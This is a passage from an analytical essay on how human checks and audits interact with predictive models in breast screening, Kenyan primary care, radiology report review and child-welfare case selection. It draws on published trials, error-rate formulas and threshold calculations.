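The table applies the five objectives to what the model controls in each screening design: clearance in Córdoba, the number of readers in Sweden and the selection of women for a scan in Stockholm.

| Objective | Córdoba: clears low-risk cases | Sweden: sets the number of readers | Stockholm: can only add a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model error alone cannot cause harm | No. A wrong low score sends a woman with cancer home | Largely. A wrong low score removes the second reader but not the first | Partly. It cannot undo a recall, but it can cause needless scans |
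| People notice errors in time | No. Nobody looks at the images of a cleared case | Sometimes. The single reader may notice | Needless scans show up quickly; missed selections do not |
| Switching the model off leaves a safe service | Only with staff for 2.7 times as many readings | Only with staff for 1.8 times as many readings | Yes. Ordinary screening continues |
| An identified person can decide and answer | No one decides the cleared case | Yes, the radiologist | For the recall decision and biopsy, but not for the selection |
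| Total harm is no greater than under existing practice | Unknown without interval cancers | Supported by the randomised trial | Depends on the trial's main result |

The Stockholm trial accidentally tested the third objective. Delays in image processing meant that 282 eligible women never received an invitation. They lost the chance of an additional scan but kept the screening they would have had anyway.

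For automatic clearance, the hardest objective to restore is noticing errors in time. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the model. A programme might also have radiologists read a random 5% of cleared examinations, which in Córdoba would have been about 1,000 examinations over 22 months. At the trial's rate of 11 known cancers in 19,917 clearances, such a sample would contain about one cancer every three years. The programme would therefore also need to match its clearances with a cancer registry, which would reveal a pattern of misses only after some women had developed symptoms.

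## Checking a decision before it takes effect

Automatic clearance leaves nobody to catch a model's mistake. A check before effect puts the person first, so the model can prompt someone to reconsider a decision but cannot change it. The check has four steps:

1. A person decides the case without seeing any output from the model and records the decision.
2. The software compares this decision with the model's result for the same case.
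3. If the two agree, nothing appears and the decision goes ahead. If they disagree and the model's score passes a set threshold, the software raises a flag and usually marks what triggered it.
4. The same person, a colleague or a panel keeps or revises the decision before anyone acts on it.

In the experiments on the order of advice, people who answered first saw the model's output afterward for every case. With a check, people see the output only when it conflicts with their decision. This saves time and leaves fewer occasions for the output to draw them away from a right answer.

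However, the absence of a flag is easy to misread. When a radiologist in the German screening programme clears a woman and Vara MG shows no alert, the model may have rated the images as normal, or its score may have fallen in a middle range where it makes no prediction. A radiologist who takes the lack of an alert as confirmation could be relying on a prediction the model did not make.

Builders also choose which decisions to check. Vara MG's safety net checks only decisions to clear a patient, so it can catch missed cancers but cannot prevent needless recalls. Similarly, a lender that checked only refusals could reverse some wrong refusals but would not stop any bad loans.

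### Errors corrected and errors added

Two products determine whether a check reduces mistakes:

$$\text{errors corrected} = E \times f \times u$$

$$\text{errors added} = R \times g \times v$$

People make $E$ wrong decisions and $R$ right ones. The model flags a share $f$ of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags a share $g$ of the right ones. People change their decision on a share $u$ of the correct flags, called the uptake, and on a share $v$ of the false flags.

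Suppose a model flags 60% of wrong decisions and 3% of right ones, and people change their decision on 70% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones. The result depends heavily on how often people were wrong to begin with.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 50 | 5 |
| Corrected | 21 | 2.1 |
| Added | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Wrong after the check | 34.7 | 8.9 |

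When errors are rare, this check increases the total number of errors. It may still be worth having if the errors it corrects do much more harm than those it adds, as when it finds missed cancers but also causes some needless recalls.

The check can also change $E$. People may decide less carefully once they expect a flag to catch their mistakes, or they may learn from the flags and make fewer. A service that cuts its staff because a check exists will probably raise $E$.

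### Blind spots that people and models share

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to $f$, because a check can only correct errors that people make and the model does not. Suppose radiologists miss 20 of 100 cancers and a model with 90% sensitivity, working alone, would miss 10. If the radiologists find all 10 of the cancers the model misses, the model can flag all 20 of theirs. If the model's misses are spread evenly across the 100 cancers, it flags 18 of the 20. If its misses are all among the radiologists' 20, it flags only 10.

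Studies of interval cancers suggest that the overlap is large. In the NHS data that Kelly and colleagues used, Google's model detected 54.1% of all cancers found within 39 months, but only 25.0% of the interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that a model marked the right place in 35% of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in another 24%. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, a model located only 3 of 18 cancers that screening had missed.

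These figures somewhat understate $f$, because not every interval cancer was a reader's mistake. Radiologists who reviewed the 46 tomosynthesis cases found no sign of cancer in 19, even though they knew the outcome. Eisemann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models detected 20–40% of the interval cancers that reviewers could see or suspect afterwards.

One cause of shared blind spots is that models learn partly from human judgements. Vara's developers took their training labels from radiologists' reports and markings, as well as from biopsies. A cancer that nobody noticed could be labelled as normal in such data, although the developers confirmed normal cases using later screening results.

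Another cause is that the person and the model often work from the same incomplete evidence. A model that reads a clinician's notes cannot flag a symptom the clinician never asked about. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this at two clinics in Nigeria, where a language model commented on community health workers' care plans and a physician then saw each patient separately. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its comments improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

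### The German safety net in numbers

The largest test of checking a decision before it takes effect is the German PRAIM study. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with Vara MG.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score passed the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
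| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

The software held back the other 1,726 alerts because no radiologist using the viewer had cleared those images. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the model made no prediction. The extra time added little to the total workload because so few alerts were shown.

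Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. This claim is probably too strong, because two radiologists read every examination in the programme. For 152,970 of the women, only one radiologist used the AI-supported viewer, and the other could not see the model's results. The other radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers.

Comparing whole groups avoids this problem but introduces others. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a difference of 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so they could account for most of the difference. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and the "normal" tags influenced that choice. The researchers corrected for this by weighting cases by their readers and the model's tag. The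 comparison also includes any effect of the "normal" tags, so it cannot isolate the effect of the safety net. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the model had wrongly tagged "normal".

Uptake is unknown, because nobody has yet reported how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer. It was about 94% if 1% of them did, and about 64% if 10% did. Follow-up over two to three years should narrow this range.

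The safety net led to the recall of at most 337 women without cancer, or 1.7 for each of the 204 cancers it found. However, 61 of those cancers were in situ (30%, compared with 20% of all cancers in the group), so finding some of them may have brought no benefit.

### Checks placed after both radiologists

Placing the check after both human readings makes it easier to measure what the check adds. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, which covered 15,356 women at six German sites, Lehnen and colleagues added to the consensus meeting the examinations that Transpara had given a score of 10. In Scotland, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) placed the check later still in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. They revealed the output of a model called Mia only after the final human decision, including any arbitration,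 and only if that decision was not to recall the woman. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the case again.

| | Germany | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 15,356 | 10,889 |
| Extra reviews | 861 | 1,345 |
| Extra recalls | 149 | 55 |
| Extra cancers | 10 | 11 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 86 | 122 |
| Needless recalls per extra cancer | 13.9 | 4.0 |

Both checks found cancers that two radiologists had missed, but they needed far more reviews than PRAIM's safety net, which needed about 11 alerts per cancer. PRAIM's threshold was stricter, and its alerts came when some of the easier misses had not yet been caught.

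How useful the extra detections are depends on the type of cancer. In the German study, only the model found ten of the cancers. Nine were invasive, all with features of luminal A, a subtype that tends to grow slowly, and the tenth was in situ. The model also failed to flag 13 cancers that the radiologists had found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the targets of several common drugs. These misses did no harm because the model was only checking the radiologists' decisions, and the radiologists had already marked the women for review. If the programme had used the model to replace a radiologist, some of these cancers could have gone unnoticed.

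Lehnen and colleagues counted 115 cancers, all of which the radiologists or the model had detected. Because this total leaves out cancers that both missed, the study cannot show how many errors the radiologists made beyond the 10 that the model corrected.

In Scotland, four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration, where the readers had decided against a recall. A mark on the image seems to have helped them see what they had not seen in the earlier discussion. All the women still need three years of follow-up before anyone can tell how many cancers remained.

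### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, checks whole consultations in a similar way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and returns comments on possible mistakes.

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get comments. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, they pressed it in 47% of visits, and some skipped it because they felt confident about the case, which is the usual problem with giving advice only on request.

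*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives rare figures on both the benefits and the harms of that version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the tool. They found a safety concern in the clinicians' first notes in 547 of them, and the tool helped to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The tool made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 consultations, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these recommendations (58%). Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result. The tool improved more consultations than it worsened, but the margin was smaller than the quality of its advice would suggest. It commented every time, whether or not the clinician had made a mistake.

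Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to run in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews the notes so far and returns a colour:

- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
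- Red means a serious concern. A message appears, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to go back on them. Checking each field solved this problem, but the model's comments on the history can now influence the diagnosis that follows, so only the first recorded step is fully independent of the model.

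#### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The results depended on getting clinicians to respond to alerts. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in that month, which could have been chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, and the larger reductions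 in errors come from this later period.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it, so the check was lowering $E$ in the formula.

The reviewing physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the model's final response on treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. Some of these errors may reflect strict or inconsistent reviewers, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Even so, green visits were better overall than red ones, although a green result did not reliably identify a safe visit.

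#### No clear effect on patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later tested in a randomised trial whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

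| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A value below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw percentages favoured the group without it. The uneven spread of patients across clinics may explain this reversal. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The confidence interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

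The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that detecting a modest improvement would require a trial of about 139,000 people. The results are compatible with effects ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

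The notes improved again. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified, so it must have faulted many responses that partly followed the advice, as well as those that ignored it.

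Low uptake is one plausible reason why better advice did not clearly improve patient outcomes. The trial added no incentives to respond, whereas the earlier study used coaching. Another is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves few failures for any tool to prevent.

#### Why better notes may not mean better care

Notes could also improve more than care does. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues compared two kinds of reviewer on the same 59 patients, chosen because the first plan looked harmful or the rating had changed sharply. Academic physicians read only the records, and the share of plans in which they found errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after the model's feedback. For physicians who had examined the patients, the share fell by 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The academics may have recognised long-term risks better,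 or the physicians on site may have known which treatments these patients would keep taking.

The Nigerian health workers received feedback on every plan, averaging 3.75 recommendations per patient. The recommendations were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices as towards them. The workers followed about a third of them and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. If $u$ is barely higher than $v$, a check depends almost entirely on the model raising far more correct flags than false ones. The model did not do this here, although the health workers said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

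### Who should resolve a flag

The person who made the decision can usually respond fastest and may have information that the model lacks. A clinician can go back to the patient, as Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, did after a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate. She listened to the child's chest and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. But the same person may defend the original decision, especially after explaining it to a patient.

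A colleague who checks a decision has less reason to defend it than the person who made it, but needs time to learn the case. Lehnen and colleagues describe a programme, studied by Ng and colleagues, in which one radiologist reviewed the examinations that only the model had flagged. Detection rose by 7%, and the consensus meeting had no extra cases to discuss.

Panels bring more experience, but they can also dismiss correct flags. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second radiologist with Google's model and asked pairs of readers to arbitrate under each centre's usual rules. The model was a full second reader rather than purely a check, but the pairs faced the same problem of judging a recall that a colleague might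 not support.

The arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls (73.8%) that the model had proposed for women without cancer. They also overruled 93 correct recalls, 80 of which were for cancers that came to light only between screening rounds or at the next round. The first reader or the model had recalled 32.4% of the women with interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still recalled after arbitration.

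The published percentages imply that the model flagged about 105 of the cancers found later. If the pairs overruled 80 of those flags, they upheld about 24%, compared with 26% of the false recalls. This estimate is rough, partly because one centre did not arbitrate cases on which the first reader and the model agreed, but it suggests that the pairs could hardly distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones in these hard cases.

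The readers had some good reasons for their doubts. In 36 of 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the model had marked entirely the wrong place, so a recall would have been right partly by accident. The model also did not use earlier mammograms, which readers check to see whether a spot has changed. In Scotland, the senior readers attributed 53.6% of their dismissals to a lack of change since the last mammogram. Giving the model earlier images, and showing readers how confident it is in each mark, might raise uptake more than adding another reader would.

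Most services could sensibly let the original decision-maker accept a flag alone but send rejected flags on serious matters to a colleague. In PRAIM, this would have added at most 1,156 reviews over 20 months to the 32,341 consensus conferences that the group already had. The colleague should see the case before learning who or what proposed each answer, because knowing that one came from software could bias their judgement. If wrongly changing a decision could also do serious harm, as with surgery, the colleague should review accepted flags too. PRAIM's consensus conference already did this, and declined to recall half of the women whose alerts a radiologist had accepted.

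### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more mistakes but produces more false flags. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular decision is wrong, given the model's score. Raising a flag is worthwhile when

$$p\,u\,B > (1-p)\,v\,C + r$$

where $B$ is the harm avoided by correcting a wrong decision, $C$ the harm of changing a right one, and $r$ the cost of the review. Take the values from the earlier invented example, in which a missed cancer counts as 2,000, a needless recall as 10 and a reading by two radiologists as 1. If reviewers act on 70% of correct flags and 4% of false ones, a flag is worthwhile once the chance of a missed cancer exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If they act on only 24% of correct flags, it has to exceed about 1 in 340. A team therefore can't set a good threshold without measuring uptake.

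It is more useful to compare the additional flags with the additional errors they correct than to average over all flags, because an average can hide that the last flags added correct few errors. De Vries and colleagues also calculated the results for a stricter threshold than the one they used.

| | Stricter threshold | Threshold used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 896 | 1,345 | 449 |
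| Recalls | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Cancers | 10 | 11 | 1 |

With the same invented values, the 449 further reviews and nine needless recalls count for 539 units against the lower threshold, and the additional cancer counts for 2,000 in its favor. The lower threshold is therefore better, unless finding that cancer early avoided only a quarter of the expected harm. But the calculation depends on one woman's cancer, so a second site could easily get the opposite result.

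The readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of their reviews of these flags. The recall rate rose with review time, from 0.8% of the shortest reviews to 31.3% of those over two minutes. Fast dismissal keeps $r$ low, but it could also become a habit, so a team should check whether readers are missing cancers in short reviews.

Too many alerts can make users less likely to act on the useful ones. Penda found that clinicians might start ignoring alerts when the threshold was too low. The model initially raised red alerts for missing details in the patient's history, but these appeared so often that Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Less serious concerns received yellow alerts, which did not interrupt clinicians. In effect, Penda used two thresholds, one for making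 a comment available and a higher one for requiring the clinician to read it.

The right threshold also depends on local routines. In London, Warren and colleagues found that the model performed similarly at two centres, but using it as second reader increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall.

Developers can go wrong by choosing a threshold for its overall sensitivity. After seeing their results, Lehnen and colleagues calculated the effect of flagging some masses with a score of 9 and dropping weaker flags based only on calcium deposits. The model's sensitivity would have risen from 88.7% to 93.0%, with 536 more examinations flagged. But radiologists had already found all five of the additional cancers the new rule would have flagged, so it would have corrected no known error. It might have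 corrected others among the examinations with a score of 9 that nobody discussed, but the programme would have to review a sample of those examinations to find out.

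## Auditing decisions after they have been acted on

A retrospective audit comes too late to change the original decision, but it can still help in two ways. A case-level audit checks individual cases for errors that staff can still correct, such as a tumour that a radiologist overlooked last month. A pattern-level audit looks for tendencies across many decisions, such as one benefits office refusing far more applications than others do in similar cases.

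### Searching past cases for missed findings

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tried a case-level audit on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, a general hospital and a cancer centre. Radiologists had already signed the reports. The audit had four steps:

1. One program searched each image for findings that could matter if a radiologist missed them, such as a lung nodule (a small spot that may be cancer) or a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung).
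2. Another program extracted the findings from the radiologist's written report.
3. The software flagged every case in which the image seemed to contain a finding that the report did not mention.
4. A radiologist who worked for the software's vendor reviewed the flags and returned the clinically relevant misses to the hospital, where another radiologist confirmed or rejected them.

The software flagged 5,289 reports (21.1%). The vendor's radiologist found relevant misses in 47 of them (0.9%), and the hospitals confirmed 35. Twenty-five of these were nodules. One patient with ovarian cancer had an X-ray reported as normal, but a CT scan confirmed that the nodule on it was a metastasis.

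A yield of 0.9% sounds hopeless, but the vendor's radiologist got through all the flags in less than five hours, at about three seconds each. If reviewers reject the false flags, the earlier rule for when a flag is worth raising becomes

$$y\,B > r$$

where $y$ is the share of flags that turn out to be real errors, and $B$ and $r$ are again the benefit of a correction and the cost of a review. Counting only the 35 confirmed misses, $y$ was 0.66%, so each miss took about 151 reviews, or less than nine minutes of the vendor's radiologist's time. Even after adding the cost of the software and the hospitals' own review, that is cheap for a missed tumour. If each flag had taken three minutes, perhaps because the reviewer had to open earlier scans, the audit would have needed 264 hours, or more than seven hours per confirmed miss.

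The review was fast, but the reviewer had no access to earlier images and nobody re-examined the 5,242 flags the reviewer rejected, so some of those flags may have been right.

The benefit $B$ also shrinks with time. The cancer centre's X-rays dated from 2018, and a small pneumothorax from that year would long since have healed or been treated. A prompt audit might have corrected the 35 misses, but Topff and colleagues had no data on patient outcomes, so nobody knows how many patients would have been better off.

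Other audits of chest images have had much higher yields. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) describes one such audit at a single NHS trust in England. Topff and colleagues also describe a tool that Cavallo and colleagues tested, which looks only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans.

| Audit | Examinations | Flags | Confirmed errors | Share of flags confirmed |
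|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues, X-rays | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 0.7% |
| Bhatia and colleagues, X-rays | 9,864 | 69 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Bhatia and colleagues, CT scans | 3,142 | 261 | 61 | 23.4% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, CT scans | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 68% |

An audit can have a high yield and still miss many errors. To limit false alarms, the NHS trust ran its image software at settings that detect only 50% to 65% of the conditions it looks for, so the software probably failed to flag many findings that radiologists had missed. Wording caused problems in both larger studies. Of the 109 flags for nodules at the trust, 65 arose because the software did not recognise the radiologist's term for a nodule, such as "lesion".

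### Language models that check reports

Language models handle varied wording better, and they can search a report for internal contradictions. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists found at least one error in 4.6% of them, such as a fracture in the right leg that the conclusion placed in the left. The model, Qwen3, caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. On 300 reports that all contained errors, it identified and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while three radiologists who also saw only the text managed between 45% and 67%.

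*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports far more false alarms. On 1,000 American reports that clinicians had not marked as wrong, a model given a single prompt raised 191 flags, of which only 12 (6.3%) were real errors. The team then had one model remove irrelevant sections and another list possible errors and re-examine each of them. This version raised 88 flags, of which 14 (15.9%) were right.

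Errors were rarer in the American sample, but that explains only part of the gap. Kim and colleagues' final version wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the correct reports, compared with about 0.5% in the Chinese study. At the Chinese study's false-alarm rate, about 70% of flags would be right even if only 1.4% of reports contained errors. The Chinese study also counted typing and punctuation mistakes, which are easier to spot. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports poor results with two older models that received no worked examples. A hospital should therefore measure the yield on its own reports before it assigns anyone to review the flags.

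A checker that reads only text cannot find a tumour that the radiologist never mentioned, and the X-ray software would not flag a nodule that the radiologist described but wrongly called harmless.

### Comparing decisions across offices

A pattern-level audit has to allow for the fact that offices handle different cases. One way is to fit a model to past decisions from all the offices, so that it gives each application $i$ a probability $p_i$ of refusal. For one office, the expected number of refusals and its standard deviation are

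$$\sum_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose an office refuses 96 of 400 applications, each with a 15% probability of refusal. The expected number of refusals is 60 and the standard deviation is about 7, so the office is five standard deviations above expectation. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Among 100 offices, though, about five would differ from expectation by more than two standard deviations through chance alone.

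The gap means that the office decides differently, but not necessarily wrongly. Its applicants may differ in ways the files don't record. It may also be the only office that applies the rules properly, since a model fitted to past decisions uses the average office as the standard.

New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), makes a similar allowance when it assesses the organisations that provide services to families. According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a model estimates each family's risk of future maltreatment when the service starts, and the agency groups the organisations by the average risk of the families they serve. This makes an organisation less likely to look worse merely because it serves higher-risk families.

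### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Auditors need to know what happened after a decision to judge whether it was wrong. But records don't include the results of actions that nobody took, such as the untried sepsis doses. A court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. When the model disagrees with the person who made the decision in these cases, either could be right.

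Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, avoided much of this problem in a study of 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. Doctors there had to decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. The researchers used data on patients who had been tested to train a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, based only on information available when the patient arrived.

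In the evaluation data, doctors had found 266 blockages, and the model predicted another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered it implausible that doctors had missed so many, because doctors had information that the model lacked. When the researchers added electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients who had an ECG.

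They therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors' decisions by recorded outcomes. For a group $V$, the two tests for error were, in simplified form,

$$\text{too much testing: } E[Y \mid V,\ \text{tested}] < y^*$$

$$\text{too little testing: } E[A \mid V,\ \text{untested}] > a^*$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if a test led to treatment, and $A$ is 1 if the patient had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. The threshold $y^*$ comes from the cost of testing and the benefit of treatment, while $a^*$ is 2%, the risk at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. Neither condition requires guessing the result of a test that was never done.

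Doctors both overtested and undertested patients. About 62% of the tests cost more than \$150,000 for each year of life they saved. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days.

Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To test this, the researchers excluded everyone who had received an ECG, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the remaining high-risk patients, the rate was still 4.3%, so doctors seem to have overlooked the risk.

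The strongest evidence came from comparing shifts, since some teams tested more patients than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference to survival. The comparison assumes that shifts differed in no other way that affected survival, which is reasonable given how similar the patients' recorded characteristics were. The extent of undertesting remains uncertain, because estimates of the missing tests ranged from 16% to almost 100% of the number doctors had ordered.

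These results also show why a simpler audit of testing rates alone can be dangerous. The teams that tested least also tested fewer of the high-risk patients. A manager who saw only the rates might have pressed the teams that tested most to test less, which could have led to deaths.

Other services can use the method if cases reach staff more or less at random. A lender could compare strict loan officers with lenient ones, because the additional loans that lenient officers approve show how borderline applicants repay. The lender would still learn nothing about applicants whom every officer refuses.

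### Case review in child welfare

Child-welfare agencies have used models to choose which open cases a caseworker's senior colleague should review. These audits examine steps the caseworker has already taken, while there is still time to correct them. But the models score the danger to the child, and a high score does not mean that the caseworker has made a mistake, so the reviewer has to check for one.

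Illinois used such a tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, and dropped it in December 2017. The non-profit Eckerd Connects had built it to compare children in current cases with children who had died or suffered severe harm in the past. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state agency's director, Beverly Walker, said that the \$366,000 programme "didn't seem to be predicting much". Several factors contributed to the failure:

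- **Missed deaths.** The tool gave no high-risk rating to several children who later died, including two under the age of two whom the agency had investigated repeatedly.
- **Poor data.** The Chicago Tribune found data-entry errors in two of the missed cases. The tool also failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the same home.
- **Misleading scores.** The agency's system presented a score of 90 as a 90% probability of death or serious injury. More than 4,100 children scored at least that high, which would have meant about 3,700 deaths or serious injuries. Eckerd Connects said that the score measured only how closely a case matched past ones and that the wording was confusing.
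- **The wrong recipients.** Caseworkers received the alerts and felt alarmed and overwhelmed, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. Eckerd Connects had recommended that only experienced reviewers with training in the model use the scores.

Eckerd Connects blamed errors in the state's data and stood by its model. Better data might have helped, but an audit has to use the records an agency actually has. The Chronicle of Social Change also mentions that the state had awarded the contract without competitive bidding, so performance may not have been the only reason for ending it.

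New York's ACS has run a similar tool since 2018 and avoids some of these problems. The model ranks about 50,000 investigations a year by the likelihood of severe harm, and a specialist unit reviews the top 3,000, or about 250 a month. Illinois gave high scores to only about 170 children a month, so the number of alerts was probably less of a problem than sending them to busy caseworkers. In New York, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. If the reviewers find a gap in an investigation, they raise it with the field office and make sure staff fix it.

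It is unknown whether this protects children. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that the agency has never studied how the additional review affects cases and considers an experiment infeasible. Because the unit has room for a fixed number of cases, a simpler comparison seems possible between investigations just above the cut-off and those just below it, which carry nearly the same risk but receive no review.

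The current model predicts substantiated allegations of abuse, which are findings by investigators, so it cannot learn from abuse that nobody reported. Families under closer scrutiny are also more likely to have a finding on record. In New York, people report Black families to the agency at seven times the rate of white families. In an internal audit obtained by The Markup, the agency acknowledged that the training data probably contained bias. It also concluded that the predictions for individual families were more often wrong than right, although the model did better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old.

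Each wrong prediction imposes a greater burden than a three-second glance at an X-ray, because the resulting review can lead to further interviews with relatives and calls to teachers. The agency does not tell families or their lawyers that an algorithm selected the case.

### How an audit can start to control decisions

An audit can change future decisions even though it leaves past ones in place. This is useful when staff learn from real mistakes, but they may instead learn to predict which decisions will be flagged. A caseworker who expects a call about every high-scoring family might start recommending that children be removed from such families without any new evidence. The model would then be influencing a stage its builders had excluded it from, and it might no longer fit the EU's exemption for tools that only detect decision patterns.

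Professional tennis offers some of the best evidence on how people respond to algorithmic correction. When a player challenges an umpire's call, the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye determines whether the ball was in or out. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how this review changed umpires' calls on balls landing within 20 mm of the line. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Within a match, umpires also became less likely to repeat the kind of error that Hawk-Eye had just overturned. A wrong "out" call stops play, which may be why umpires became more reluctant to make one.

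Almog and colleagues found no decline in umpires' accuracy within 100 mm of the line, so review did not make them careless. Kellogg Insight, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that umpires became more accurate overall but made more mistakes on close serves. Hawk-Eye overrules umpires immediately and in front of a crowd, so a private audit report months later would probably have a weaker effect. Hawk-Eye also measures almost exactly where the ball landed, so umpires who learn to agree with it are usually learning to make correct calls, whereas caseworkers who learn to agree with a risk score may just be copying its errors.

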